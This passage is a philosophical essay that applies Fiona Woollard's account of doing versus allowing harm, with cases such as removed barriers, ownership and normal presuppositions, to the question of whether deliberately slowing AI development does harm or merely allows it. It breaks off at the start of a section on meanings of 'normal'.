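# Does slowing AI do harm or allow it? Removed barriers and the normal course of events

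## Doing harm, allowing harm and the chain of facts between them

AI restraint is the deliberate slowing, pausing or withholding of AI development or release by companies or states. It can leave people worse off. A patient may wait longer for a treatment that AI would have helped to find, or the public may face systems from careless developers because the careful ones held back. Many people hold that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, so whether those who slow AI do these harms or only allow them affects how good their reasons must be. In *If This Is My Body*, the philosopher Fiona Woollard (2013) sets out a test for telling the two apart. The test is easiest to learn from her own cases, which involve boulders, cars and bank accounts rather than AI.

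### Push and Non-Interpose

A poisonous snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he gets to a hospital at once. In Woollard's case Push, a boulder blocks his only route. Bob pushes it, and it rolls down the slope and kills a man named Victor. In Non-Interpose, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor, who cannot get free. Bob could stop it by driving his car into its path, but then he would not reach the hospital in time. He does not block the boulder, and Victor dies.

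Bob's motive and the stakes, his life or Victor's, are the same in both cases. Yet most people think he may refuse to block the boulder but must not push it. The usual explanation is the doctrine of doing and allowing, the principle that doing a harm takes more justification than allowing the same harm. Woollard gives a more careful version in *Double effect, doing and allowing, and the relaxed nonconsequentialist*. Some costs to the agent, or some chances of producing a greater good, would justify allowing a harm but not doing it.

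The snakebite pair covers only the costs. Woollard's *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* addresses the greater good with a second pair of cases. In the first, a mountain rescue worker is driving two badly injured men to hospital when she passes a third man, Charlie, in the path of a rolling boulder. If she stops to save him, the other two will die, so she may drive on. In the second, the boulder is blocking the road, and she may not push it onto Charlie to get the two men through, even though this would also save two lives and lose one. Arguments about AI restraint usually appeal to a greater good, so this pair fits them better.

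Giving up the doctrine of doing and allowing harm would have consequences that are hard to accept. Either people may kill to protect their own projects about as freely as they may now decline to give to charity, or their duty to give up those projects to save strangers is about as strict as their current duty not to kill.

A person can act and still merely allow harm, so this distinction differs from the one between acting and not acting, though the two are easily confused. In an interview with Richard Marshall, *On Doing and Allowing Harm*, Woollard gives the example of someone who cancels a direct debit to a charity. She acts, but she only stops her own money from helping, so she merely allows whatever harm follows. The philosopher Jeff McMahan describes a man who needs an expensive operation to avoid disfigurement and snatches a wallet. The owner chases him and takes it back, but still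 only allows the disfigurement. So signing a ban or switching off a training run is not enough to show that a government or company does harm.

### Foot's sequences

The modern debate began with Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. Philippa Foot's central idea, which she developed over several essays, is that we think of a harm as the result of a particular sequence. A coroner who reports what someone died of is picking out such a sequence. Foot described four ways in which a person can stand to one:

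- She may initiate it, as when she pushes an unbraked vehicle down a slope towards a cliff.
- She may sustain it, keeping it going when it would otherwise have stopped.
- She may enable it, as when she kicks away a rock that would have halted a vehicle already rolling.
- She may forbear to prevent it, as when she could put a rock in the vehicle's way and leaves it rolling.

Initiating and sustaining are doing harm. Enabling and forbearing to prevent are allowing it, even though enabling takes an action.

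*Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences* (Woollard 2008) clarifies two points about this account. First, the question is always whether someone does or allows one particular harm. Shelly Kagan imagined a king who saves his queen from choking while stabbing her in the thigh. She is better off on balance, but he has still done the harm to her leg. Second, the order of events does not matter. In a case from Warren Quinn, a man who has always lit his aged neighbour's furnace rushes off to save five friends instead, and the neighbour freezes. Quinn objected that the man clearly allows this death, although no threat was under way before he left. Woollard asks whether the man's behaviour is part of the fatal sequence or only a condition of it, regardless of which came first.

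Woollard points out that Foot never explains what puts one fact inside a sequence and leaves another, such as the unlit furnace, outside it as a mere condition. The obvious repairs fail. Limiting the sequence to real causes doesn't help, because on most theories of causation the line between causes and conditions depends on the interests of the person asking. Requiring that energy pass from the agent to the victim, or that every link be a fact about something present, would wrongly exclude most shootings. In most guns the trigger releases a catch that was holding back a spring, so the shooter kills by removing an obstacle. Woollard concluded that Foot's account was promising but incomplete.

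### The test, step by step

The 2013 article fills the gap by sorting facts. A substantial fact is one fit to be part of a sequence. Other facts are normally background conditions. Suppose lightning strikes a tree and the tree crushes Jones. Nobody explaining his death would mention that he was not wearing a suit of reinforced steel, though it would have saved him. As a procedure, the test runs like this:

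1. Find the fact about the agent's behaviour on which the harm depends. If a vase falls beside someone who sits still, the relevant fact is that she did not catch it. That she did not move is the wrong fact, because she could have moved and still missed.
2. List the facts through which that first fact bears on the harm.
3. Ask of each fact, including the first, whether it is substantial.
4. If substantial facts run unbroken from the behaviour to the harm, the agent does harm. If the first fact is not substantial, or bears on the harm solely through one that is not, the agent merely allows it.

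The third step matters most. The main way for a fact to be substantial is to be positive, meaning that it is about what is the case and not merely what isn't. Woollard makes this precise with a test from Jonathan Bennett. A fact is positive if most of the ways a person could have moved at that moment would have made it false, and negative if most would have made it true.

In Push, Bob pushed the boulder, it rolled down the slope, it hit Victor, and Victor died. Very few of the movements open to Bob would have pushed that boulder, so the first fact is positive. The later facts are positive too, so the chain from Bob to Victor's death is unbroken and Bob does harm. In Non-Interpose, the relevant fact is that Bob did not drive into the boulder's path. Almost anything he could have done then would have made that true, so this fact is negative. It is relevant to Victor's death through another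 negative fact, that there was no car in the way. The boulder's rolling is still a substantial fact, but no substantial fact connects Bob to it, so he allows the harm.

An absence can still become part of a sequence in two ways. The first is through entitlement. Blair (2015), in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, a review of Woollard's 2015 book, says that the absence of a barrier is "relatively substantial" if the barrier belonged to the victim, if its owner had legitimately authorised it for the victim's protection, or if the victim had some other claim to it that did not rest on need. So if someone drives a parked car out of a boulder's path, it matters whose car it is. The second is through a departure from normal presuppositions, the things we take for granted. If Bob pumps the oxygen out of a bedroom, the lack of oxygen is part of what kills the person sleeping there.

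Philosophers agree about the Push case but much less about barriers. In *Non-Standard Doing of Harm Without a Justificatory Bypass*, Reed and Hershenov (2026) were still disputing a paper in which Woollard and Kingma treat a pregnant woman's body as a barrier.

The word "solely" in the fourth step needs care. Kicking away the rock in front of a rolling vehicle is a positive fact, but it matters only because the rock is then missing. If the rock had been too small to stop the vehicle, neither its absence nor the kick would have made a difference. Blair proposed a counterexample to the test in which a man pushes a car down a slope, the moving car sets off a landslide, the landslide sweeps away a rock that would have stopped the car, and the car goes over a cliff. The man has plainly done harm, even though there is an absence in the middle of the chain. Woollard replied that the death would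 still have depended on the push if somebody else had moved the rock at the last minute, so the push does not matter solely through the missing rock.

Blair then considers a stabbing. The victim dies because no blood reaches his brain, and the death depends on the stabber only through that absence, which raises the question of whether the stabber merely allows it. Blair thinks the only way to deny this is to call a stopped blood supply contrary to normal presuppositions, and he doubts that it works. A simpler reply seems to be that Woollard counts absences among the victim's own resources as relatively substantial, and a man's blood is his own.

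Woollard also amends her account to handle the case of Bob's gun. The catch belongs to Bob, so when he pulls the trigger he seems only to withdraw something of his own that was holding the harm back. Woollard replies that the catch helped to build up the pressure that fires the bullet, so it was part of the threat all along. She therefore adds that the absence of a resource belonging to the agent counts as relatively substantial if that resource is part of the harmful sequence.

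Woollard leaves one further condition largely unexplored. We don't usually say that someone did or allowed a harm if it came about through a string of unlikely coincidences, or wholly through another person's independent will. A poisoner is still responsible if an innocent servant carries in the food, and Elizabeth I was still responsible for killing Mary, Queen of Scots, even though an executioner acted on her order. Woollard does not discuss AI, but a rival company that decides for itself to release a dangerous system looks much more independent than a servant or an executioner.

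### Imposition and belonging

So far this only classifies behaviour. To explain why it matters which side of the line Bob falls on, Woollard begins with an observation by Frances Kamm. One driver swerves into a tree to avoid hitting a pedestrian. Another drives into a tree to save a pedestrian from something else. Both drivers may suffer the same loss, but the first is keeping himself from intruding on the pedestrian, while in the second case the pedestrian's need intrudes on the driver.

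She distinguishes two kinds of imposition. Causal imposition occurs when a chain of substantial facts connects one person's behaviour to an effect on something that belongs to another. Doing harm imposes on the victim in this way. Normative imposition occurs when a person has a moral duty to make some substantial fact about her body or resources hold for someone else's sake. A duty to prevent harm therefore imposes on the agent.

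Quinn had already argued that a ban on doing harm is what makes a person's body his own. If others may use or destroy his body whenever they stand to gain more than he stands to lose, it belongs to the community. Frances Howard-Snyder pointed out that this shows we need some strong rights, but not why they should be rights against having harm done to us. We could just as well give priority to rights over the upper half of the body.

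Woollard answers that something belongs to me only if I am protected against two kinds of imposition, and that the doctrine provides both protections. A car isn't really mine if anyone may take it whenever they need it, so I need protection against causal imposition. It also isn't really mine if I must hand it over whenever someone needs it more than I do, so I need protection against normative imposition. Neither protection obliges other people to look after my things. If I get soaked in a sudden storm, I still have authority over my body, even if you are standing next to me with a spare umbrella.

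If my body belonged to me in a stronger sense, one that ruled out allowing harm to it as firmly as doing harm to it, everyone else would have to put their bodies at my service whenever mine was in danger, and I would owe them the same. Nobody would then have much freedom left to use their own body.

Woollard concludes that some version of the doctrine is true if anything belongs to anyone, and she thinks a person's body is one clear case. She does not say what else belongs to whom. "Belonging" in her sense requires less than legal ownership (a rented car belongs to the driver for the week), and she expects many disputes about doing and allowing to turn out to be disputes about belonging. AI will raise many of these, such as who, if anyone, has a claim on a company's continued work.

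A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raised a fair worry about Woollard's 2015 book, *Doing and Allowing Harm*. Woollard builds her classification to fit our intuitions about cases, and her defence to fit what belonging requires. Nothing guarantees that the two will always match, especially as she allows that there may be further ways for a fact to be substantial. The worry doesn't affect Push, but it applies to the less usual kinds of substantial fact, which AI cases depend on.

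### The doubts of Bennett and Kagan

Many philosophers deny that the distinction matters. Foot, in *Killing and Letting Die*, names James Rachels, Michael Tooley and Bennett among them. Bennett's case is the most systematic. In his 1980 Oxford lectures, *Morality and Consequences*, he favoured a line between harm that happens "because he did" something and harm that happens "because he didn't". He later made this precise by counting the ways the agent could have moved. He argued that the distinction, once made this clear, obviously has no moral importance, because if someone died as a result of how you behaved, it doesn't matter how many other ways of behaving would have had the same result.

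According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Kagan objects that proposed analyses of the distinction classify cases wrongly. On one test, an agent does harm if the victim would have been better off had the agent never existed. In a counterexample, a king refuses food to a younger brother who has squandered his inheritance, and the brother starves. Had the king never existed, the brother would have had the throne, so the test counts the king as doing harm, though he clearly only allows it. When Kagan refines the test to cover the agent's particular reaction, it counts every case of allowing harm as doing harm. Together, the two critics leave the distinction's defender with analyses that seem morally important but misclassify cases, and one that classifies cases fairly well but seems morally trivial.

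Woollard objects that tests like Kagan's assume the agent's behaviour must make the difference to whether the harm occurs. In her example, an assassin shoots Victor while a second assassin waits to do it if the first hesitates. The first assassin killed Victor, even though Victor would have died anyway. The sequence account gets this right because it follows the sequence that actually led to his death. Woollard does not mention AI developers, but the case is awkward for anyone who defends building a dangerous system on the ground that somebody else would have built it.

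Woollard replies to Bennett that the number of alternatives does matter. A duty to make some positive fact true dictates fairly exactly what I must do with my body or my goods, and so puts them at another person's use. A duty to keep a positive fact from being true leaves me free to do nearly anything else. This seems right, and it gives Bennett's measure a moral significance that he thought it lacked, but it does not show that the measure is correct. Quinn imagined a man, Henry, in a room where dust will settle on a circuit and set off a fatal explosion unless he moves. Almost any movement would prevent the explosion, so on Bennett's measure Henry does harm by sitting still, but most people think he would only be allowing it. In 2013 Woollard declined to endorse any particular analysis of positive and negative facts, but her later book developed Bennett's analysis into a more complicated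 one.

Woollard also has a more modest argument that works even on Bennett's terms. *Doing/Allowing and the Deliberative Requirement* (2010) starts from the fact that nobody can check every foreseeable effect of every action. We must notice the harms that stand out to a reasonably careful person. Harm we would do as a by-product tends to stand out, because it would happen if we acted and not otherwise, while harm we would merely allow tends not to. So people who do incidental harm have usually failed to pay attention in a way that people who allow it have not. The argument is of little use for AI restraint, because critics loudly name the possible harms in advance.

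### How much justification, and for what

Even if all of this succeeds, an act that does harm is not necessarily wrong. The protections are strong defaults that other considerations can outweigh. Woollard accepts in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II* that a person may do a trivial harm to avoid a significant personal sacrifice. Killing in self-defence is a familiar case of justifiably doing serious harm.

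Harm is also not acceptable just because someone allowed it rather than did it. In the interview with Marshall, Woollard says that you must wade in to save a drowning child even if the rescue will almost certainly break your legs, though you need not give your life. Parents who fail to feed their children are not excused even if they are only allowing them to starve.

In Rachels's best-known objection, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance. Jones goes in to do the same, finds the boy already face down in the water, and watches. Jones seems just as bad as Smith, so Rachels concluded that whether someone kills or lets die makes no moral difference in itself. Quinn replied, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports, that the doctrine is about how much justification a harm needs, not how bad an unjustified harm is. The police need less justification than a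 private citizen to enter your home without permission, but a police break-in with no justification is, if anything, worse than a burglary.

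## Whose barrier was removed: the parked car and the safety net

Critics of AI restraint often claim that if careful companies slow down, careless ones will do more harm to the public. In effect, they accuse someone of removing a barrier. Philosophers have never agreed on whether removing a barrier counts as doing harm or allowing it, because the person who removes it acts and someone dies as a result, but the threat that kills them was already on its way.

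### Drive-Away

Woollard builds her view of barriers on a pair of cases called Drive-Away. As before, Bob needs to get to hospital and a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped. This time a parked car in the boulder's path would stop it, but Bob drives the car away and the boulder kills Victor. The car belongs to Bob in one version and to Victor in the other.

Woollard holds that Bob merely allows Victor's death if the car he takes is his own, but does harm if it is Victor's, even though Bob's movements and the boulder's route are the same in both versions.

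Woollard's test treats the two versions alike until the last step, which depends on who owned the car. Bob's driving the car off is a positive fact, but it is relevant to Victor's death only because the car was then missing from the boulder's path. The car's absence is a negative fact, so without the last step, Bob would merely allow the death whoever owned the car. But if the car is Victor's, he has lost protection that belonged to him, and Woollard counts its absence as part of the sequence that killed him. If the car is Bob's, Victor has only gone without something of Bob's that could have helped. She compares taking Victor's car to stealing a parachute. Someone who takes Fred's parachute before a jump has only removed a barrier, but he has clearly done harm to Fred.

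Woollard calls absences like these "relatively substantial" because they count as part of the sequence leading to one outcome but not to others. The missing car is part of the sequence that led to Victor's death, but if plants grow where it used to block the sun, its absence is only background to their growth.

In 2013 she gave a simple rule. The absence of the victim's resources is relatively substantial, and the absence of the agent's resources is not, apart from special cases like the catch in Bob's gun. Her 2015 book also has to cover third parties, contracts and promises. Barry (2019), in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, reports its conditions. The absence of a potential barrier is relatively substantial if either of these is true:

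- The victim has the claim on the barrier, or has obtained the liberty to use it from a third party.
- The victim has a claim on the barrier that does not rest on need, and the barrier does not require the continued use of resources belonging to the agent.

Blair's summary of the book leaves out the clause about the agent's resources, which matters a good deal for promises. Suppose Bob has promised Victor that he will leave his own car where it is. Victor now has a claim that doesn't rest on need, so on Blair's summary Bob does harm by driving off. With the clause included, Bob seems only to allow harm, because the shield is still his car, though he wrongs Victor by breaking his promise. If Bob had rented the car to Victor for the week, it would belong to Victor in Woollard's sense, and Bob would do harm by taking it.

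The conditions also apply to a stranger's car. If the stranger left it there to protect Victor, Bob does harm by driving it away. If she just happened to park there, Victor's only connection to the car is his need for it, so Bob merely allows Victor's death, though he also commits theft.

### Does ownership belong in the test?

Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, thinks that a snakebitten Bob may save himself in his own car even though Victor is sheltering behind it, but may not take Victor's car to do so. In her view, Bob must sacrifice more when the car is Victor's because he would otherwise be harming Victor. She insists that the harm explains the moral judgement, although it may look as though a judgement about theft has shaped the description of what Bob did.

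Woollard was discussing *Responding to Global Poverty*, by Barry and Gerhard Øverland. Barry disagrees with Woollard and classes both versions of Drive-Away as enabling harm. He says taking Victor's car is worse because it also violates Victor's property rights, and because Bob gives up more by leaving a car where it is if the car is his own. The second reason fails in the snakebite version, where Bob loses his life by leaving the car, whoever owns it. The point about property rights is much harder to answer. Barry wants to draw the line between doing and allowing before any moral thinking starts, so that we can then ask whether the line matters. Everyone already agrees that violating property rights matters, so if the line depended on those rights, we couldn't test independently whether it matters.

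Woollard anticipated this objection in her 2013 article. On her account, doing harm imposes on the victim, and we can't tell whether Bob has imposed on Victor without knowing what belongs to Victor. She adds that there are too many cases like Drive-Away to dismiss them all as moral feelings distorting our classifications. This is a reasonable defence of the classification, but Barry's objection still limits its use. People who disagree about who was entitled to a barrier can't settle the matter by asking whether removing it did harm, because the answer depends on who was entitled to it.

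### McMahan's net, respirator and village

McMahan's *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (1993) became the standard discussion of removed barriers. McMahan started from pairs of cases, which *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* sets side by side, rather than from ownership. In one pair, a person jumps from a burning building and a firefighter puts a self-standing net underneath. Either the jumper's enemy takes the net away, or the firefighter moves it because two other people need it at another building. In another pair, a respirator is keeping someone alive. Either an enemy sneaks into the hospital and switches it off, or a doctor does so with official approval. McMahan thinks the enemy does harm in both pairs, while the firefighter and the doctor merely allow it.

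His other well-known case, Impoverished Village, comes from Bennett. Your accountant has misunderstood you and is about to sign away a tenth of your income to save lives in a remote village. You phone and tell him not to. It would be very strange to say that you killed the villagers.

McMahan draws three factors from these cases: who provided the barrier, whether it sustains itself, and whether it is already operating. Removing a barrier merely allows harm if the person removing it also provided it and it either needs more from him or is not yet operating. The enemy does harm because he didn't provide the net. The firefighter did provide it, and although it stands up by itself, nobody has landed in it yet, so he merely allows harm. The same is true of the accountant, who has not yet signed.

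Woollard challenges McMahan's rule by changing the village case. Suppose your money is in an account that sends its interest to the village every month, and the villagers have fed themselves on it for over a year. The aid is already operating, and you have nothing left to do. On McMahan's rule, you would do harm by withdrawing the money. Woollard thinks you would still merely allow harm, as long as the money is yours. She points out that even in the original case, the accountant does all the work, and you "provided" the money only in the sense that it belongs to you. Once McMahan counts that as providing it, she sees no reason for him to deny that a barrier needs more from you whenever it needs the continued use of what is yours.

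Woollard seems right about the accountant, but her verdict on the bank account is less secure, because the villagers may have arranged their lives around the money. Lippert-Rasmussen (2015) argues in *Are Enabling and Allowing Harm Morally Equivalent?* that enabling harm is harder to justify than allowing it, partly on the basis of cases in which people reasonably believe that an obstacle will stay in place and act on that belief. If the villagers stopped planting crops because the payments always came, withdrawing the money could leave them worse off than if you had never helped. Woollard grants that you may owe them notice, but she treats this as an extra responsibility that doesn't change the classification. Her position is consistent, but it means that much of the moral question depends on reliance, which her test for barriers doesn't measure.

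Perhaps readers of McMahan's cases respond only to motive, since the enemy is malicious and the firefighter is admirable. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* therefore makes everyone a private citizen and gives the person who moves the net the same motive in both versions. He needs it to save his wife, Violet, who is trapped in another burning building. He seems to permissibly allow the jumper's death if the net is his own, but to impermissibly do harm if it is the jumper's. This pair isolates ownership better than McMahan's because nothing else changes.

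Woollard's view is harder to accept when a man pulls away his own net because the fire might damage its expensive frame. Many people would call this murder, and the philosopher Kai Draper says so of a very similar case. Hardly anyone would call it murder if the man had declined to bring the net out. Woollard replies that the difference between acting and not acting also matters morally, separately from the difference between doing and allowing harm. A ban on withdrawing your net restricts only what you do with the net, whereas a duty to fetch it makes demands on your body. So allowing harm by acting takes more justification than allowing it by not acting, even though both count as allowing.

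### Four ways to classify a removed barrier

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts the main views into four groups and adds a case, Gallows, that troubles several of them. An innocent man stands on a gallows with a noose around his neck. Someone pulls the lever, the trapdoor opens, and he hangs. Physically, the person at the lever has only removed the floor that was keeping the man alive. The verdicts on the main cases come out like this:

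| View | Enemy takes the net | You phone the accountant | Bob takes Victor's car | Bob takes his own car | Gallows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All doings (Quinn, Bennett) | Doing | Doing | Doing | Doing | Doing |
| All allowings (Foot, Rickless) | Allowing | Allowing | Allowing | Allowing | Doing, for Rickless |
| Mixed (McMahan, Woollard) | Doing | Allowing | Doing | Allowing | Depends on the details |
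| Third category (Hanser, Hall, Barry and Øverland) | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither | Probably doing, for Barry and Øverland |

Quinn and Bennett can point out that some ordinary killings, including most shootings, work by removing something, so removing an obstacle can't be a general excuse. Their view also needs no theory of property. But it implies that you kill villagers when you phone your accountant, and that someone who ducks out of the way of a missile does harm to the person behind her. Quinn thought his account might need "special amendments" for withdrawn aid, but never explained what they were.

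Samuel Rickless argues that all these cases are allowings because the threat to the victim already exists and needs no help from the person who removes the barrier. He thinks the enemy's malice misleads us about the burning building. A passer-by who moved the net away from one jumper to save five others would seem merely to allow the one death. That is plausible, but the firefighter put that net there, and it never belonged to the jumper. The case of the man who takes the jumper's own net to save Violet is harder for Rickless to explain, because the man has no malice that could account for our reaction.

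Rickless treats Gallows as an exception. He says nothing was threatening the man until the lever moved, so whoever pulled it started a new harmful sequence. This gives the right verdict but is hard to reconcile with his view of Quinn's case, in which an old man freezes when nobody lights his furnace. There, Rickless finds an existing threat in the worsening weather and the old man's vulnerability to cold. But gravity was pulling on the man on the gallows the whole time, and he was vulnerable to it. Rickless needs to explain why cold counts as a threat already under way and gravity doesn't.

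*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* suggests that Foot should count removing the victim's own barrier as sustaining a sequence that would otherwise have stopped, and so as doing harm. Philosophers usually read her as treating every removed barrier as enabling, and so as allowing harm.

The mixed view most easily explains the net and village cases, which is why it attracts people. But if the executioner in Gallows owns the trapdoor, the man stays alive only through the continued use of the executioner's property, and on McMahan's rule opening the trapdoor might count as withdrawing aid, which would be absurd. Woollard's account seems to face the same problem, since the missing floor is the absence of something that belongs to the executioner. Her amendment for guns offers a solution. Like the catch in Bob's gun, the platform of a gallows is part of the threat as well as a barrier to it,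 because it holds the man at the height from which he drops.

Other philosophers classify removing a barrier as neither doing harm nor allowing it. Matthew Hanser calls it preventing people from being saved. He thinks this is morally equivalent to allowing harm, other things being equal, but worse if the resources the victim needs do not belong to the agent, so his moral verdicts are close to McMahan's. Timothy Hall calls it denying resources. He argues that its moral status, unlike that of ordinary killing, depends largely on who has a right to the resource. The rule against killing, unlike the rules about resources, rests on personal rights that people have before any political arrangement exists. If Hall is right, arguments about removed barriers are partly about politics.

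Barry and Øverland look for two features. One is a relevant action, meaning that the explanation of how the agent mattered to the harm refers to something she did. The other is a complete causal process running from that action to the victim. An agent does harm if both are present, enables harm if there is a relevant action but no complete process, and allows harm if neither is present. They think an agent must sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it.

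Barry and Øverland have an answer to Gallows, or at least to a very similar case. In their case Dislodge, a woman named Sue removes a rock that holds a cart in place at the top of a hill. She doesn't push the cart, but she releases its stored energy, and they count that as a complete process. Opening a trapdoor under a man also releases stored energy. Woollard asks what transferring energy and releasing it have in common that makes both suitable links. The question is fair, because without an answer Barry and Øverland seem to have chosen the list of permitted links to fit the cases.

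Barry groups enabling with doing, and apart from allowing, because enablers "give rise to cost", meaning that the victim would have been fine if the enabler had been absent. This works well for the enemy and the net, but less well for Bob's own car. If Bob vanishes just before he gets in, the car stays put and Victor lives. If Bob had never come to the hillside, his car wouldn't have been there either, and Victor would have died anyway. Whether Bob gives rise to a cost therefore depends on whether his car disappears along with him, which is hard to decide without asking whose contribution the car was.

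In practice, Woollard and Barry are closer than their labels suggest. Both think that driving your own car away is harder to justify than standing by and easier to justify than pushing a boulder at someone. They still disagree about Victor's car and about some cases where nobody's property is at stake. For example, Barry and Øverland think it is plainly impermissible to pull away a rock to protect your own limb from one runaway cart when this lets a second cart kill somebody else, but Woollard doesn't find this plain.

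### What 720 people thought about a missing rock

Barry and Øverland's case for a third category draws partly on surveys. Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, published in 2014, ran three online experiments, each with 240 people in the United States whom they recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Nobody could take part in more than one. Each person read a single short story about John, Tom and a runaway cart. There were four stories:

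- In Push, John pushes the cart down the hill at Tom.
- In Stayback, the cart is already rolling and John doesn't put a rock in its way.
- In Remove, John takes away a rock that would have stopped the cart.
- In Interpose, John puts down a rock that stops Tom from getting out of the way.

Each story had a culpable version, in which John knew that Tom would be hurt and could easily have behaved differently, and an innocent version, in which he couldn't have known. Each of the eight versions had 30 readers. People in the first experiment chose between "doing harm" and "allowing harm". People in the second could also choose "enabling harm". People in the third rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that John should compensate Tom. Each cell below gives the result for the culpable version first, then the innocent one.

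| Story | "Doing", with two options | "Enabling", with three options | Mean rating for compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 83%, 57% | 13%, 53% | 6.2, 4.9 |
| Stayback | 10%, 7% | 20%, 17% | 4.3, 2.6 |
| Remove | 63%, 20% | 37%, 63% | 5.9, 2.5 |
| Interpose | 60%, 40% | 53%, 77% | 6.0, 2.6 |

The two-option results count against the claim that common sense treats every removed barrier alike. Remove fell between Push and Stayback, and the majority answer changed from "doing" to "allowing" when John didn't know about the danger. In the compensation ratings, people held John about as responsible for removing the rock as for pushing the cart when he was culpable, but no more responsible than if he had stood by when he was innocent. This is some evidence that people treat removing a barrier as a separate category.

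The evidence that they have a separate concept of enabling is weaker. More than half of the readers chose "enabling" for the innocent version of Push, which every philosopher in this debate calls doing harm. They may have chosen it only as a milder word, because John had done nothing blameworthy. In the culpable version of Remove, "enabling" beat "doing" by one response out of 30. Overall, the difference between Remove and Push in how often people chose "enabling" fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

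None of the stories mentions who owned the rock, so the experiments don't test Woollard's view. On her account, a rock that nobody has a claim to is a different case from a rock that Tom put there to protect himself, and readers may have imagined either. A better test of her view would keep the same cart and rock and change only the owner. Woollard wonders whether people would disagree about Victor's car as they do about the rock. She points out that Barry and Øverland don't distinguish between cases that divide opinion, cases in which someone removes a barrier, and cases in which no intact sequence links the agent to the harm, though these needn't be the same cases.

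Surveys like this can show that a philosopher is wrong to say "we all think" something, but they are less good at showing which classification is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most philosophers in this field want to capture part of common-sense morality while accepting that common intuitions about particular cases can be mistaken. Fiery Cushman and colleagues also found evidence that people's moral appraisal of an action affects whether they call it doing or allowing. If this happened with the readers of Remove, their answers reflect how much they blamed John more than the structure of what he did.

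### When ownership decides the matter

In Woollard's test, who owns the barrier matters only if the missing barrier is the agent's sole connection to the harm. Blair's case of the car and the landslide shows how much depends on whether that connection is the only one.

Blair first considers a loose reading of the word, on which the man who pushes the car does harm because there are positive facts between his push and the death, such as the rolling car and the sliding earth. He shows that this reading gives the wrong result in Impoverished Village. Your phone call also leads to positive facts, since the accountant rings the bank and someone there types on a keyboard, so you would count as doing harm to the villagers.

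The reply that Blair attributes to Woollard avoids this by asking whether the harm would still depend on the agent if the barrier's absence did not. If the money had failed to reach the village for some unrelated reason, your phone call would have made no difference, whatever the bank clerk did in response. Your call therefore contributes to the harm only through the missing money. The man's push would still have mattered if someone else had moved the rock, so he does harm regardless of who owned the rock.

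In Drive-Away, if a tow truck had already taken the car, nothing Bob did with it could have affected Victor, whether the car was Bob's or Victor's. In both versions, Bob affects Victor only through the car's absence, so the question of ownership has to be answered at that step.

Blair also worries about tests that ask whether one fact depends on another. Suppose you fire a gun at Smith, but Jones has rigged it to go off at the same instant if you don't fire. The bullet leaves the barrel either way, so it doesn't seem to depend on you, yet you have obviously shot Smith. Woollard suggests looking more closely at the sequence, where some smaller fact, such as the pressure on the trigger, will depend on what you did. Blair answers that Jones's device can be as intricate as the sequence. He may be right, but any account that relies on dependence between facts will face this problem.

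### Trade agreements

In cases with boulders and nets, it is easy to see what blocked what, but much of the harm that governments and companies cause, or fail to prevent, passes through rules and payments. Barry and Øverland do not try to extend their analysis of causal processes to these cases. Woollard thinks the idea of an intact sequence extends to them quite naturally. A registrar pronouncing a couple married, an online donation and the enactment of a law can all be links in such a sequence, although it would be odd to explain any of them by a transfer of momentum.

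Woollard's example is the unfavourable trade agreements that rich countries negotiate with poor ones. If such an agreement deepens poverty, the rich countries may have contributed to the harm or only failed to prevent it. To decide which, Woollard would first ask whether an action of theirs was relevant to the harm, and whether that action removed a barrier to it or stopped one from forming. Barry and Øverland ask this too, but Woollard adds that we need to know what claims each side has to the barrier. If the poor have a claim to it that doesn't rest on need, the rich countries' behaviour looks like doing harm. If the claim belongs to the rich countries, it looks more like allowing harm.

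She doesn't say which is true, and it probably depends on the agreement. A poor country's tariff on imported grain is its own law, so a rich country that pressures it into dropping the tariff looks rather like Bob taking Victor's car. A rich country that stops giving a poor country's sugar special access to its market looks more like Bob taking his own car. The tariff case is still not quite the same as Drive-Away, because the poor country signed the agreement, while Victor never gave Bob the keys. If Victor had given Bob the keys because Bob had something he badly needed, we would have to decide whether Victor could still complain about losing the car.

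## What counts as normal: the absent actor and the missing oxygen

An absence can become part of a harmful sequence even if nobody had a claim to the missing thing. Woollard thinks this happens when the absence contradicts a normal presupposition, something people take so much for granted that nobody would think to mention it. If steady AI progress is such a presupposition, a slowdown may do harm where it would otherwise only allow it. Whether it is depends on what "normal" means, which Woollard's examples leave open.

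### Staying away and pumping out the air

Foot remarked, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that an actor who fails to turn up for a performance generally spoils it rather than just allowing it to be spoiled. This is odd, because all he did was stay away. Blair explains how Woollard reaches the same verdict. The actor's failure to appear is a negative fact, so it would usually be a background condition. But everyone assumes that actors come to their own performances, so his absence is substantial. The theatre then cancels the show, which is a positive fact, and the audience is disappointed. The chain from his absence to their disappointment is unbroken, so he does harm.

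When Bob pumps the oxygen out of a bedroom and the sleeper dies, his pumping is a positive fact, but it affects the sleeper only through a negative one, the absence of oxygen. Without the rule about presuppositions, Bob would merely have removed a barrier to the sleeper's death. Because we take oxygen for granted, its absence counts as part of what killed the sleeper. The rule can therefore turn inaction into doing harm, and it can stop an action from counting as the mere removal of a barrier.

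In the interview with Marshall, Woollard describes absences like these as disruptions to the way we can reasonably expect the world to be. But "expect" can mean predict, as when a farmer expects rain in April, or demand, as when a teacher expects homework from a pupil who has never handed any in.

The Notre Dame reviewer of *Doing and Allowing Harm* doubts that Woollard's examples belong together. The audience is disappointed because people acted on their belief that the actor would come. Another of her examples is Graeme, who ruins his teeth by not brushing them, and nobody's beliefs about brushing affected his teeth. The bedroom case is similar, since the sleeper would have suffocated whatever anyone assumed about the air. The actor's case looks more like that of the villagers who stopped planting crops because the payments always came. Perhaps what matters in his case is that people relied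 on him.

### Three meanings of "normal"

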